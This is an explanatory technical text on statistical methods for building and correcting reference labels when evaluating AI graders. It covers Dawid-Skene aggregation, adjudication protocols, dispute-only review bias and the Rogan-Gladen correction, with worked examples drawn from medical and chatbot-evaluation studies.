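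With pass/fail labels, the unknowns are the share of outputs that are truly good and each expert's sensitivity and specificity. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm estimates them by alternating between two steps:

1. Use the current probability that each output is good to estimate the share of good outputs and the experts' error rates.
2. Use these estimates to recalculate the probability that each output is good.

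The share of "pass" votes is a natural starting point for the calculation. *SkillAggregation* (2024) instead starts with random accuracies between 50% and 100%. In the following example, three experts labelled five outputs.

| Output | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Starting probability that it is good | After one iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass | pass | pass | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 2 | pass | pass | fail | 0.67 | 0.87 |
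| 3 | fail | fail | pass | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 4 | fail | fail | fail | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| 5 | pass | fail | pass | 0.67 | 0.73 |

The starting probabilities add up to 2.67, so the model begins with an estimated 2.67 good outputs and 2.33 bad ones. Expert A passed outputs 1, 2 and 5, which together count as 1 + 0.67 + 0.67 = 2.33 good outputs. A's estimated sensitivity is therefore 2.33 / 2.67, or 87.5%. A failed outputs 3 and 4, which count as 0.67 + 1 = 1.67 bad outputs, so A's estimated specificity is 1.67 / 2.33, or 71%. The same calculations for B and C complete the error table.

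| Expert | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 87.5% | 71% |
| B | 62.5% | 86% |
| C | 75% | 57% |

In the second step, the model asks how likely the observed labels would be if the output were good, and how likely if it were bad. Output 2 received a pass from A, a pass from B and a fail from C:

good: 0.533 × 0.875 × 0.625 × 0.25 = 0.073

bad: 0.467 × 0.286 × 0.143 × 0.571 = 0.011

The first factors are the estimated shares of good and bad outputs. The new probability that output 2 is good is 0.073 / (0.073 + 0.011), or 0.87. Output 5 also received two passes and one fail, but its probability is only 0.73. Its second pass came from C, who passes an estimated 43% of bad outputs, compared with 14% for B.

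The algorithm repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing. Dawid and Skene call the algorithm a "slow but sure way" to reach its estimates. It returns the probability of each possible label for each item, and an error table for each expert. With more than two categories, the table shows how often the expert gives each label to items of each true category.

Five outputs are far too few for a reliable result. If we continue the iterations, the model eventually estimates that A makes no errors and adopts all of A's labels, only because A sided with the majority on all five outputs. Analysts can prevent this by adding imaginary observations to the error tables. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026), which combined labels from two language models, gave each one the equivalent of 2 imaginary correct labels and 0.5 of each kind of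 mistake per category. The same additions here would keep A's estimated sensitivity below about 91%.

### Recovering error rates without known answers

It may seem impossible to learn how accurate experts are from their labels alone. The simplest case that works has three experts whose errors are conditionally independent and who are each equally accurate on good and bad outputs. If two of them have accuracies a and b, they agree with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), which we can rewrite as

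2 × agreement − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

Let x be the left-hand side for a given pair. Three experts form three pairs, which give three equations for the three unknown accuracies. For expert A, the solution is

(2a − 1)² = x(A,B) × x(A,C) / x(B,C)

Suppose A and B agree on 81.5% of items, A and C on 72.5%, and B and C on 67.5%. The values of x, which is twice the agreement rate minus 1, are 0.63, 0.45 and 0.35. If a is A's accuracy, then (2a − 1)² = 0.63 × 0.45 / 0.35 = 0.81, so A is right 95% of the time. The same calculation gives 85% for B and 75% for C. With only A and B, we would have one equation for two unknowns, so many pairs of accuracies would fit an agreement of 81.5%.

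Experts may be better at recognising good outputs than bad ones, so the general model estimates sensitivity and specificity separately. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, compare the number of unknowns with the number of independent frequencies of label combinations in the data. For R experts giving yes/no labels, there are 2R + 1 unknowns and 2^R − 1 independent frequencies.

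| Experts per item | Unknowns | Independent frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 |

Three experts are therefore the minimum without further assumptions. The experts must also do better or worse than guessing, and the outputs must include both good and bad ones. Even then, a solution in which the experts are mostly right fits the data just as well as one in which they are mostly wrong and every true label is reversed, so developers have to assume the first.

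Two raters can be enough to estimate error rates if they label two groups of items with different shares of good and bad. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, proved this for medical tests. If each test has the same error rates in both groups, there are six unknowns (four error rates and two prevalences) and six independent frequencies from which to estimate them. They applied the method to two skin tests for tuberculosis, using 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7% and 72% of the people in these groups were infected, and that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. Among 362 patients with tuberculosis proven by culture, the tests missed 3.0% and 3.3%. The close match is encouraging, although these patients came from the same sanatorium study that supplied the second group.

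Developers with two experts per item might try this with outputs from a weak model and a strong one. But experts may miss more of the strong model's mistakes because they are more persuasive, which would make the experts' error rates differ between the groups. Splitting the items at random avoids that problem but leaves both groups with about the same share of good outputs, so the second group adds no useful equations. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) groups items by a model's own scores. The method requires that experts' error rates do not vary with the score among items with the same true label. Bad outputs that the model scores highly and the experts mistake for good would violate this condition.

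### How shared errors mislead the model

For each item, the Dawid-Skene model selects the label that best explains the pattern of agreement among the experts. If all the experts make the same mistake on an item, the model selects their wrong label.

The three experts who fail together on 10% of items are each right 85% of the time. If they err equally often on good and bad outputs, each pair agrees on 90.6% of items, and the equation above gives an accuracy of 95%. The model would overrate every expert by ten percentage points. It would also assign every unanimous label a probability of being right close to 100%, although only about 88% are right. Collecting more items would make these estimates more precise without correcting them.

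With three experts, the model has as many unknowns as frequencies, so it can fit these data perfectly without revealing the experts' shared failures. A fourth expert gives six more frequencies than unknowns, which allows the fit to be tested, but Walter and Irwig warn that such tests may have low power. If the fourth expert shared the same failures, two-against-two splits would occur on 1.5% of items, while the model would predict 1.3%, a difference of less than one item in a trusted set of 500.

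The results can be worse when only some of the experts share errors. Suppose experts A and B trained together, are each right 80% of the time, and are both wrong on 15% of items. C is right 90% of the time and errs independently. The model would estimate that A and B are each right 95% of the time and C only 77%. It would then choose the same labels as a majority vote, which are right about 84% of the time, less often than C alone. Torrance (1994), in *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests*, found the same pattern in simulations, where the model underestimated the error rates of observers with dependent errors and overestimated those of independent observers.

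Statisticians disagree about how much it matters in practice when conditional independence fails. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) derives the latent class estimates for three tests and concludes that they "clearly have no basis" in that case. Simulations in *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) showed generally small bias, even when another characteristic of the patient moderately affected both tests. *Effects of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic test performance* (Torrance‐Rynard) also reports relatively small bias in many cases, but more serious bias when a disease is rare and the tests give many false positives.

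These findings are compatible, because the bias depends on how strongly the errors are related. We can probably learn little from the reassuring simulations about experts who have all learned the same wrong fact or who all find the same fluent answer convincing. A trusted set for a strong model can also resemble the unfavourable screening case, with few bad outputs and some experts who mark good ones as failing. The 2016 study found that adding a term for related errors worked well when bias was present. But this term is one more unknown, and with three experts there are no spare frequencies to estimate it from.

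### Vote or model for a small expert panel

Walter and Irwig compared the two approaches using chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. Three experienced readers examined the X-rays for thickening of the membrane around the lungs. The readers missed 14%, 25% and 16% of cases when measured against the majority vote, while the statistical model estimated that they missed 24%, 36% and 25%.

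The model's higher figures are plausible because a majority vote leaves out some real cases, which makes the readers who missed them look better. But the standard errors were 11 to 17 percentage points because only about 90 of the men had the condition. Errors shared by the other two readers could also explain why the second reader appeared weak.

We can use the published estimates to calculate the model's label for each of the eight combinations of readers' labels. It matches the vote in every case, but the model also shows how doubtful each label is. If only the first or only the third reader reported thickening, the man had about a 27% chance of having it, compared with about 6% if only the second reader did. A developer could use these probabilities to decide which items to review again, provided the experts' errors are close to independent.

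A vote and a statistical model should agree when three experts have similar ability. The model will choose one expert's label over that of the other two only if that expert is far more accurate. If two experts are each right 85% of the time and good and bad outputs are equally common, the third must be right more than 97% of the time to outweigh them.

A small trusted set rarely contains enough labels to establish such a difference. If an expert labels 50 items and is right 85% of the time, the estimate of their accuracy has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, even when we know every right answer. The margin is wider when the model must also estimate the answers, and wider still for specificity if only a few of the 50 outputs are bad. Scales with more points need many more estimates. The five anaesthetists in Dawid and Skene's data used a four-point scale, so the model had to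 estimate 60 error rates. Walter and Irwig expect such estimates to be very unstable except in very large samples.

One remedy is to assume that all the experts have the same sensitivity and specificity, which Walter and Irwig recommend for some small data sets. This makes the estimates more stable, but the model can then no longer weight experts differently, which is its main advantage. It can still improve on a vote if the experts make one kind of mistake much more often than the other, as Cecil and Freedman's annotators did. Another remedy is to supply outside information about the experts. The software in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* accepts prior information about raters' quality and their common mistakes. The GitHub study gave its model 400 human labels to treat as correct, which also let it work with only two raters. Errors in those labels would bias the estimates.

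Not every expert has to label every item. The programming guide for Stan, a statistical modelling language, describes a model that simply leaves out missing labels. If each expert is equally accurate on good and bad outputs, developers can estimate three experts' accuracies from two labels per item by rotating the pairs (A and B, A and C, B and C) across items. If each expert is right 85% of the time, 100 items per pair would give each estimate a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. That could identify a very poor expert but would be too imprecise for weighting experts by small differences in accuracy.

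When a few experts each label a few dozen items, taking the majority of three blind labels per item is usually better than using a statistical model. The majority is easy to check, and a model's label would seldom differ from it for a good reason. A model becomes more useful when each expert labels hundreds of items, when experts differ widely in ability, or when a calculation or test can confirm the answers to some items.

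Published practice also favours majority voting. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, examined 591 publications that introduced text datasets. Among the roughly 200 that had labels to combine, 34% used majority voting, 14% had someone settle the labels by hand, and only two used Dawid-Skene. Another tried a probabilistic method and reported that majority voting worked better. Klie and colleagues cite studies in which more elaborate methods produced better labels than majority voting, but also call it a strong baseline. Many of the datasets relied on crowdworkers, whose abilities probably vary more than those of experts, so the case for a statistical model should be weaker with an expert panel.

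In 46% of the publications, the method was unclear or unreported, which can conceal large differences in quality. Labels from the two experts with 85% accuracy would be right 85% of the time if the developer tossed a coin to settle splits, 93.9% if a third expert settled them, and 97% if the developer dropped the split items. Klie and colleagues recommend publishing each annotator's original labels, which would let others see where the experts disagreed and try a different method.

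Voting and statistical models both use experts' labels without their reasons. Some graders in *IMProofBench* rejected valid proofs because they didn't know a theorem. Two such graders would outvote a colleague who knew it, and a statistical model would treat the colleague's verdict as a mistake. The model would also lower the estimated accuracy of an expert who holds a defensible minority view on a contested item.

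## Adjudication and consensus panels

In adjudication, someone reviews a disputed item, often after seeing the earlier labels and the reasons for them, and decides its gold label. Unlike a majority vote, adjudication can keep a correct minority label, but it also lets people influence one another, so the reliability of the result depends on who saw what before deciding.

### Tie-breakers and senior adjudicators

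In the simplest protocol, two experts label every item independently and a third labels the items on which they differ. In *Diagnostic accuracy of handheld fundus photography*, pairs of ophthalmologists independently graded photographs of the retina. If they disagreed about whether a disease was present, a third graded the photograph too, and the median of the grades became the label. The median is useful on a scale with several grades, where three people may give three different answers. Unordered categories have no median, so developers need another rule for three-way splits.

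A tie-breaker who can't see the earlier labels simply casts a third vote. In *Assessment of Automated Disease Detection in Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Using Two-Field Photography*, the arbitrators saw neither the earlier grades nor the software's analysis. Tie-breakers who see the earlier labels can weigh the reasons behind them, but they may also anchor on one or defer to a well-known colleague.

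Some protocols refer disagreements to a more experienced person. In the Egyptian study *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy in patients with diabetes*, three ophthalmologists graded each photograph. Unless all three agreed, one of two consultants with at least 14 years of experience decided, so a single consultant could overrule a two-to-one majority.

A senior adjudicator improves the final labels only modestly compared with a tie-breaker who is as accurate as the original experts. If two independent experts are each right on 85% of yes/no items, a tie-breaker with the same accuracy brings the final labels to 93.9%. An adjudicator with 95% accuracy would bring them to 96.5%, and a perfect one to 97.75%, because both experts are wrong on the other 2.25% and nobody reviews those items. Disputed items are also likely to be harder than average, so an adjudicator will probably be less accurate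 on them than usual.

### A senior adjudicator for myeloma records

Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records*, needed gold labels to test an AI system that answers questions about patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The answers were spread across years of hospital documents. The protocol had four steps:

1. Two of four oncologists answered each of 500 questions about 100 patients. They saw neither each other's answers nor any AI output, and could abstain if the documents did not support an answer.
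2. If their answers matched, the shared answer became the gold label. This settled 326 questions.
3. If they differed, or if only one had answered, a senior haematologist saw both responses side by side, with the oncologists' comments and the documents they had selected. The haematologist could adopt either answer or give a different one. This settled another 143 questions.
4. The team dropped the other 31 questions. Both oncologists had abstained on 29 of them, and the haematologist abstained on two.

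The haematologist also recorded why each of the 143 questions had needed adjudication. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

| Reason for adjudication | Questions |
|---|---|
| The answers were equivalent | 56 |
| One oncologist made an error or omission that would not affect treatment | 52 |
| The oncologists reached conclusions with different implications for treatment | 12 |
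| The question or the evidence was ambiguous | 10 |
| Only one oncologist had answered | 8 |
| The answers differed only in detail | 5 |

In 61 of the 143 cases, the oncologists did not really disagree. Stricter answer formats might have prevented many of these apparent disagreements, leaving the haematologist more time for the 12 most important disputes.

The protocol's weakness is its dependence on the haematologist, who drafted the questions, trained the oncologists and settled their disputes. A mistaken belief held by the haematologist could have entered the labels at any of these stages. Moll and colleagues list the lack of a second adjudicator as a limitation.

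The haematologist later reviewed the 115 questions on which the AI system's answer differed from the gold label. The system was right and the gold label wrong on 11 of them, and on another 39 both answers were defensible. The 11 may be an underestimate, since the haematologist was partly checking their own earlier decisions and knew which answer came from the system. The 39 far exceed the ten ambiguous cases that adjudication had identified. An ambiguous case can look settled if two experts choose the same defensible answer, or if the adjudicator picks one of two defensible answers.

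### Discussion until the experts agree

In a consensus panel, experts first label the items alone, then compare their labels and discuss any differences until they agree. The resulting labels can be much more or much less accurate than a majority vote. For example, if three experts are each right on 85% of items and err independently, their majority vote is right on 93.9%. If anyone who is right can always convince the others, the panel is wrong only when all three start out wrong, so 99.7% of its labels are right. But if two of the experts always defer to the same confident colleague, the panel is only as accurate as that colleague, at 85%.

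An expert who can point to evidence has a good chance of persuading the rest of a panel. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, compared discussion with voting for grading diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Three retina specialists graded 1,958 photographs on a five-point scale, from no disease to the most advanced form. They then discussed every photograph they had disagreed on until they reached full consensus.

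Individually, the specialists had caught between 74.4% and 82.1% of the cases that that consensus graded as moderate or worse disease. A majority vote of their original grades would have caught 88.1%, missing about one case in eight. Most changes from the majority grade to the consensus were small, with a two-step difference on 27 photographs and none larger. Discussion raised the severity grade more often than it lowered it.

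These figures assume that the consensus was right, and no independent test, such as another type of scan, confirmed it. Some indirect support comes from a comparison with three general ophthalmologists who graded the same photographs. A specialist examined why their majority grade sometimes differed from the consensus. The most common reasons were missed microaneurysms (36%), which are tiny bulges in blood vessels, and image artefacts (20%), such as a speck of dust that appears in many photographs. Graders can check for both by looking at the photographs again after a colleague points them out.

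Krause and colleagues' tests of an AI model provide further support. They measured its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one. For mild or worse disease, sharper images raised the AUC from 0.952 to 0.984 when the consensus was the reference, but by only about 0.01 when the majority grade was. This difference would be expected if discussion had picked up small lesions that the vote missed. The test wasn't fully independent, because the team had tuned the model on other photographs with consensus grades. Still, a developer who relied on the majority grade would have seen only about a third of the improvement measured against the consensus.

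### When discussion overrules the majority

When a dispute is about interpretation, it is harder to tell whether discussion has improved the labels. In *Counting Under Disagreement* (Koomullil, 2026), three people labelled 651 short descriptions of grants to American universities, taken from tax filings, as "research", "not research" or "unclear". They disagreed about whether the purpose was research in 152 cases.

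They then settled these 152 cases together, and every decision was unanimous. Their workbook showed no machine labels. It listed the three original labels in shuffled order to hide who had given each one, but people discussing a case together can hardly stay anonymous.

In deciding whether each of 152 texts was "research", the panel agreed with the majority of the three readers' original labels on 99. It chose "research" for 46 of the 84 texts that only one reader had originally labeled that way, but overturned a "research" majority on only 7. On 109 texts, the final label matched that of the reader who had used "research" most often, compared with 85 and 57 for the other two readers.

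That reader may have noticed clues that the others had overlooked, or may have defined research more broadly and persuaded the others. The panel's unanimity does not show which happened, because the discussion was meant to produce agreement and the panel recorded no reasons. The readers often split on texts that gave only the name of a field or programme, which suggests that interpretation played a large part. A rule for such names might have settled many of the disputes, but the panel left its codebook unchanged, so a new reader would face the same doubts.

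The choice of reference labels changed Koomullil's estimate of the value of grants for research, from $11.29 billion with one reader's labels to $13.49 billion with the adjudicated ones.

A written reason for each decision would have taken little extra time and can be useful beyond the disputed item. *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment* (2020) divided ten non-specialist eye-care professionals into two groups. One group saw only which of their labels were wrong, while the other also saw experts' discussions of the cases. Seeing the discussions significantly improved their understanding of the correct diagnoses.

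### Anonymous rounds

The Delphi method is meant to let experts exchange reasons without rank influencing their answers. They answer separately, see one another's answers and arguments without names, and answer again, usually for a fixed number of rounds.

*Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* used a similar procedure. Three radiologists first interpreted each image independently. If they disagreed, they labelled it again one after another, in a random order that changed each round, and left comments for the others. They could see the earlier labels and comments but not who had written them. The process ended when they agreed on every finding, including details such as location and severity, or after two rounds, though one panel continued for up to three more rounds on unresolved findings. A majority vote settled any remaining disagreements.

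Because the radiologists could work at different times, the procedure was easier to schedule than a meeting. Hiding their names also protected against the influence of vocal leaders, a known problem with expert panels. But anonymity does not hide a two-to-one split, so a dissenter still knows they are outnumbered and may give in just to finish the task. More rounds give dissenters more chances to be persuaded by evidence, but also to tire of disagreeing. Developers can keep the labels from every round and look for dissenters who changed their label without any new argument in the comments.

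### Escalation and revised guidelines

Repeated disputes over the same point may mean the labelling instructions are unclear. Goldfarb and colleagues therefore look for patterns in the disputes that their senior expert settles. If experts keep disagreeing on one standard, or their alpha on it falls below the required 0.67, the team revises the definition or the rating scale and tries again.

Even with clear instructions, some disputes remain because reasonable experts hold different views. Goldfarb and colleagues refer these to a larger group, which applies the same guidelines and takes a majority vote if it cannot agree. This makes the label less dependent on any one person, but a six-to-five vote produces the same kind of label as a unanimous decision. The team acknowledges that this "collapses ambiguity that may itself be substantively meaningful" and plans to record ambiguous cases in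 future.

Revising guidelines also makes some earlier labels outdated, including unanimous ones. Krause and colleagues, for example, found that some specialists were using a wider definition of a related condition, swelling in the centre of the retina. The panel settled on the standard definition and reassessed every image that might show the condition, even if the specialists had agreed on it.

Clearer guidelines will not resolve every disagreement. In *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*, Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019) studied 36 experts and 4,543 adjudicated cases of sleep staging. The experts' backgrounds, the quality of the data and the clarity of the guidelines all affected how often the experts disagreed at first and whether adjudication resolved the disagreement. Rewriting guidelines does not improve a poor recording.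 Developers also risk rewriting a standard until experts apply it consistently but it no longer measures what the developers care about.

### Four kinds of judgement on the same chatbot answers

Cecil and Freedman had several groups check the same medical text, so their study shows how much the choice of reference matters. They divided 541 chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and infectious diseases in children into short passages. The first annotators were eight medical professionals, six students in medical training and six AI researchers. On the 1,741 passages that contained factual claims and had at least two annotators, they unanimously found an error in only six, disagreed on 402 and unanimously passed the rest.

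GPT-5 then searched the passages for factual errors and flagged 389 that the annotators had passed. These and the 402 disputed passages made up most of the 834 sent for adjudication. The rest were 35 passages in which the team had asked a chatbot to insert an error that nobody then found, and eight in which annotators had found an error but GPT-5 had not.

Two groups, 21 general practitioners and 156 fact-checkers, separately adjudicated the whole pool. The practitioners first judged each passage from their own knowledge, then read the comments from the annotators and GPT-5 and could change their verdict. The fact-checkers read the same comments but also had to look for a reliable source before deciding. The practitioners found errors in 692 passages and the fact-checkers in 596.

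The adjudicators often disagreed. A practitioner and a fact-checker gave the same verdict about 73% of the time. Two fact-checkers who saw the same passage agreed 67% of the time, an alpha of about 0.15. Most passages had only one adjudicator of each kind, so a different adjudicator might well have given a different label.

The next table shows how the reference affected precision and recall for GPT-5 and for individual annotators. Precision is the share of their flags that match the reference, and recall is the share of the errors listed in the reference that they found.

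| Reference | GPT-5: precision, recall | Individual annotator: precision, recall |
|---|---|---|
| Passages on which the first annotators were unanimous | 2%, 83% | not applicable |
| The same, plus the practitioners' verdicts | 90%, 71% | 87%, 21% |
| The same, plus the fact-checkers' verdicts | 90%, 80% | 75%, 20% |

When only the unanimous labels are used, nearly all of GPT-5's flags appear to be false alarms, because that reference contains just six errors. A team that relied on those labels alone would probably have discarded a useful grader. But GPT-5 could not have replaced the annotators, because it missed 29% of the errors in the practitioners' reference, including some the annotators had caught.

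The medical professionals were the least thorough of the first annotators. They found 12% of the errors in the practitioners' reference, while the students found 22% and the AI researchers 37%. The students and researchers had to consult at least one source for each answer, while the professionals could rely on memory. The groups judged different passages, so this comparison is only suggestive.

### How far to trust the adjudicated labels

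The adjudicated references are clearly better than the unanimous labels, but they probably overstate how many errors the annotators missed, partly because of the practitioners' questionnaire. Before the practitioners read any comments, 65% of their judgements reported an error. Those who had found no error, or were unsure, then said how they would judge the passage "assuming the comments are correct", which raised the share to 85%. Practitioners who had already reported an error did not get this question, although they could revise their answer. Nearly a quarter of the final error judgements therefore depend on assuming that the comments were correct, and GPT-5, the grader under test, wrote some of those comments.

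The fact-checkers' results are more reassuring on this point, because they had to look for outside evidence and still confirmed 90% of GPT-5's flags. However, they read the comments before they searched, which may have influenced where they looked.

The definition of an error also changed between the stages. The first annotators did not have to verify references, whereas the practitioners' instructions counted an incorrect or non-existent publication as a minor error. Some of the errors the annotators "missed" were therefore ones they had not been asked to find. This change cannot explain all the missed errors, because in 35% of their judgements the practitioners reported, before reading the comments, an error serious enough to hinder the patient's actions or understanding.

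Contributing to the pool also helped GPT-5, since adjudicators could confirm the errors it found. Cecil and Freedman measured this effect by running GPT-5 nine more times and scoring the new flags without further adjudication. Against the practitioners' reference, the median precision was 82% instead of 90%, and recall was 67% instead of 71%. Nine runs of Gemini 3.5 Flash had a median precision of 83% and recall of 59%. The precision of these new runs is probably underestimated, because a new flag counts as a false alarm even if an adjudicator would have confirmed it.

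Practitioners found similar gaps in a second dataset, MedExpert, a published set of expert-labelled medical answers. They reviewed 65 passages that GPT-5 had flagged and the original experts had passed, and found errors in 51. They also reviewed 59 passages in which the original experts had reported an error and GPT-5 had not, and confirmed only 32. The practitioners defined errors more broadly than the original experts did, which could explain many of the additional errors but not why they rejected 27 of the original ones.

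### The bias from reviewing only disputes

Adjudicators in these studies mostly reviewed items on which earlier verdicts conflicted. In the chatbot study, around 900 passages entered the practitioners' reference without review, because the annotators and GPT-5 had all passed them. If 5% of these contained an error, GPT-5's recall would be about 67% instead of 71%.

The bias is easier to see when developers compare a grader with one expert and review every disagreement. Suppose the grader and the expert each give yes/no verdicts on 1,000 outputs. Both are wrong on 40, only the expert is wrong on 60, and only the grader is wrong on another 60. Each is then right on 900 outputs, or 90%. They disagree on 120, and a perfect adjudicator labels all of these correctly.

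| Outputs | Who is right | Grader's score before review | Grader's score after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 840 | Both | right | right |
| 60 | Only the grader | wrong | right |
| 60 | Only the expert | wrong | wrong |
| 40 | Neither | right | right |
| **Apparent accuracy** | | **88%** | **94%** |

After the review, the grader appears to be 94% accurate, although its true accuracy is still 90%. It made 100 mistakes, but only 60 of them disagree with the gold labels, because the labels contain the same mistake on the other 40 outputs.

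The review improved the labels, from 90% right to 96% right, but made the estimate of the grader's accuracy worse. Before the review the estimate was two percentage points too low, and afterwards it was four points too high. The expert's own errors had been costing the grader 60 points out of 1,000, while shared errors gave it 40. Perfect review removes the 60 and leaves the 40. In general, if s is the share of outputs on which both are wrong and e is the share on which only the expert is wrong,

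apparent accuracy before review = true accuracy + s − e

apparent accuracy after review = true accuracy + s

Reviewing only the disputes therefore makes the estimate worse whenever e is less than twice s.

This can also reverse a ranking. A second grader might be right on 92% of the outputs and make errors that are independent of the expert's. It shares only about 8 of its 80 errors with the expert, so it appears to be 92.8% accurate after its disagreements with the expert are reviewed. The first grader is less accurate but appears better, at 94%, because it shares more of the expert's errors.

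Pooling the disputes from both graders removes much of the bias. If the second grader's errors are also independent of the first's, it would be right on about 37 of the 40 outputs that the expert and the first grader both got wrong, so those 37 would go to review. But language models often make the same mistakes, which makes pooling less effective.

*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* compared an algorithm with a national screening programme's human graders. When the two agreed on an image's severity and specialists had not adjudicated it, the study used their shared grade as the reference. Any mistake they shared on these images would therefore count as correct for both. This would raise both measured accuracies by the same amount, leaving the difference between them unchanged but making each look better than it is.

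### Sampling the items on which everyone agreed

The remedy is to also send the adjudicator a random sample of the items the graders agreed on. In *Impact of targeted diabetic retinopathy training for graders in Vietnam*, arbitrators received every image on which two graders disagreed and a random 40% of all images.

In the example, the grader and the expert agree on 880 outputs and are wrong on 40 of them. If the adjudicator reviews a random one in ten of these, or 88, we would expect about four wrong labels. Multiplying by ten gives an estimate of 40 shared errors. Subtracting these from the 940 outputs the grader appeared to get right gives its true score, 900.

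The estimate is imprecise because it depends on so few errors. If the adjudicator had happened to find two errors instead of four, the estimate of the grader's accuracy would be 92%, and if the adjudicator had found six, it would be 88%. The following table shows the cost of greater precision if each review takes five minutes and the adjudicator earns $130 an hour, the rate for the practitioners in the chatbot study.

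| Agreed outputs reviewed | Wrong labels expected in the sample | Margin of error for the grader's accuracy (95%) | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 | 4 | ± 3.6 points | $950 |
| 200 | 9 | ± 2.2 points | $2,200 |
| 352 | 16 | ± 1.5 points | $3,800 |
| 880 | 40 | none | $9,500 |

The adjudicator should not know which outputs come from the sample, because someone who knows that the expert and the grader agreed will be inclined to approve the label. It is better to mix agreed and disputed outputs and hide the earlier verdicts until the adjudicator has recorded their own. Even then, the adjudicator will miss any mistakes in the sample that they share.

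Developers who only want to measure the grader, not correct every label, can get a smaller margin of error from the same number of reviews. Reviewing all 120 disputes and 88 agreed outputs takes 208 reviews and gives a margin of 3.6 points, the same as a random sample of 208 from all 1,000 outputs. Reviewing a random 50 of the disputes and 158 of the agreed outputs would reduce the margin to about 2.9 points, provided the developers weight the two groups by their true sizes.

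## Calibrating a grader against a reference that contains errors

Adjudication removes many wrong labels but not all of them, so developers compare an imperfect grader with a reference that also contains errors. If they know how often the experts are wrong, they can correct the comparison for those errors. The corrections assume that every item has a right answer, which experts sometimes miss.

### Measured and true accuracy

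Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, 600 good and 400 bad. An expert with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80 fails 60 of the good outputs and passes 80 of the bad ones. The grader has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90, so it fails 30 of the good outputs and passes 40 of the bad ones. The grader is right on 93% of outputs and the expert on 86%.

If their errors are conditionally independent, both will pass 600 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 513 of the good outputs. The same multiplication gives the other counts.

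| Expert | Grader | Good outputs | Bad outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass | pass | 513 | 8 | 521 |
| pass | fail | 27 | 72 | 99 |
| fail | pass | 57 | 32 | 89 |
| fail | fail | 3 | 288 | 291 |

The developers see only the totals. The grader agrees with the expert on 521 + 291 = 812 outputs, so its measured accuracy is 81.2% instead of 93%. It appears to be wrong on the other 188, but on 129 of those the expert made the mistake. The grader's measured false-pass rate, the share of bad outputs it passes, is also too high. The expert failed 380 outputs and the grader passed 89 of them, or 23.4%, but most of those 89 were good, and the true rate is 10%.

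In general, let g be the share of good outputs, s and t the expert's sensitivity and specificity, and S and T the grader's. Then

agreement = g × [sS + (1 − s)(1 − S)] + (1 − g) × [tT + (1 − t)(1 − T)]

A flawless grader (S = T = 1) would reach only 86% agreement with the expert, which is the expert's own accuracy. A grader that copied all the expert's verdicts would reach 100% agreement but be only 86% accurate. If the grader's errors are independent of the expert's, agreement cannot exceed 86%, so a grader tuned past that level has started to reproduce the expert's mistakes.

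Expert errors can also reverse the ranking of two graders, even when all the errors are independent. This expert is less reliable on bad outputs, so measuring agreement gives too little weight to catching them. A second grader with a sensitivity of 0.99 and a specificity of 0.83 would be right on 92.6% of outputs and agree with the expert on 81.4%, narrowly beating the first grader on agreement. Developers who chose it would get a grader that passes 17% of bad outputs instead of 10%.

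### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Often the developers mainly want to know what share of a model's outputs is good. The expert passes 540 good outputs and 80 bad ones, or 62% of the total. This observed pass rate is sg + (1 − t)(1 − g), and solving for g gives

g = (observed pass rate + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

With the expert's error rates, the formula gives (0.62 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.42 / 0.70 = 60%, which is the true share.

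In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a formula for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to automated graders, treating the grader as the screening test and using human labels to estimate its sensitivity and specificity. The formula requires error rates that hold for the outputs being graded, whether it is correcting an expert's pass rate or a grader's. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), Choi, Kuai and colleagues point out that these rates cannot be estimated from a single noisy label per output. Developers need either adjudicated examples or repeated labels combined with a statistical model like the one Dawid and Skene proposed.

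The correction in the example is small because the expert's two kinds of mistake nearly cancel. The expert would pass 41% of the outputs from a weaker model, of which 30% are good, and 83% of the outputs from a stronger model, of which 90% are good. The true difference between these two models is 60 percentage points, but the expert's labels would show a difference of only 42.

The denominator, s + t − 1, is a standard measure of test quality called Youden's J. Dividing by a small J magnifies sampling error in the pass rate. The next table shows the 95% margin of error for a corrected pass rate from 200 labels, assuming 60% of outputs are good and the developers know the expert's error rates exactly.

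| Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden's J | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 | ± 7 points |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.7 | ± 10 points |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.4 | ± 17 points |
| 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.2 | ± 34 points |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.1 | ± 69 points |

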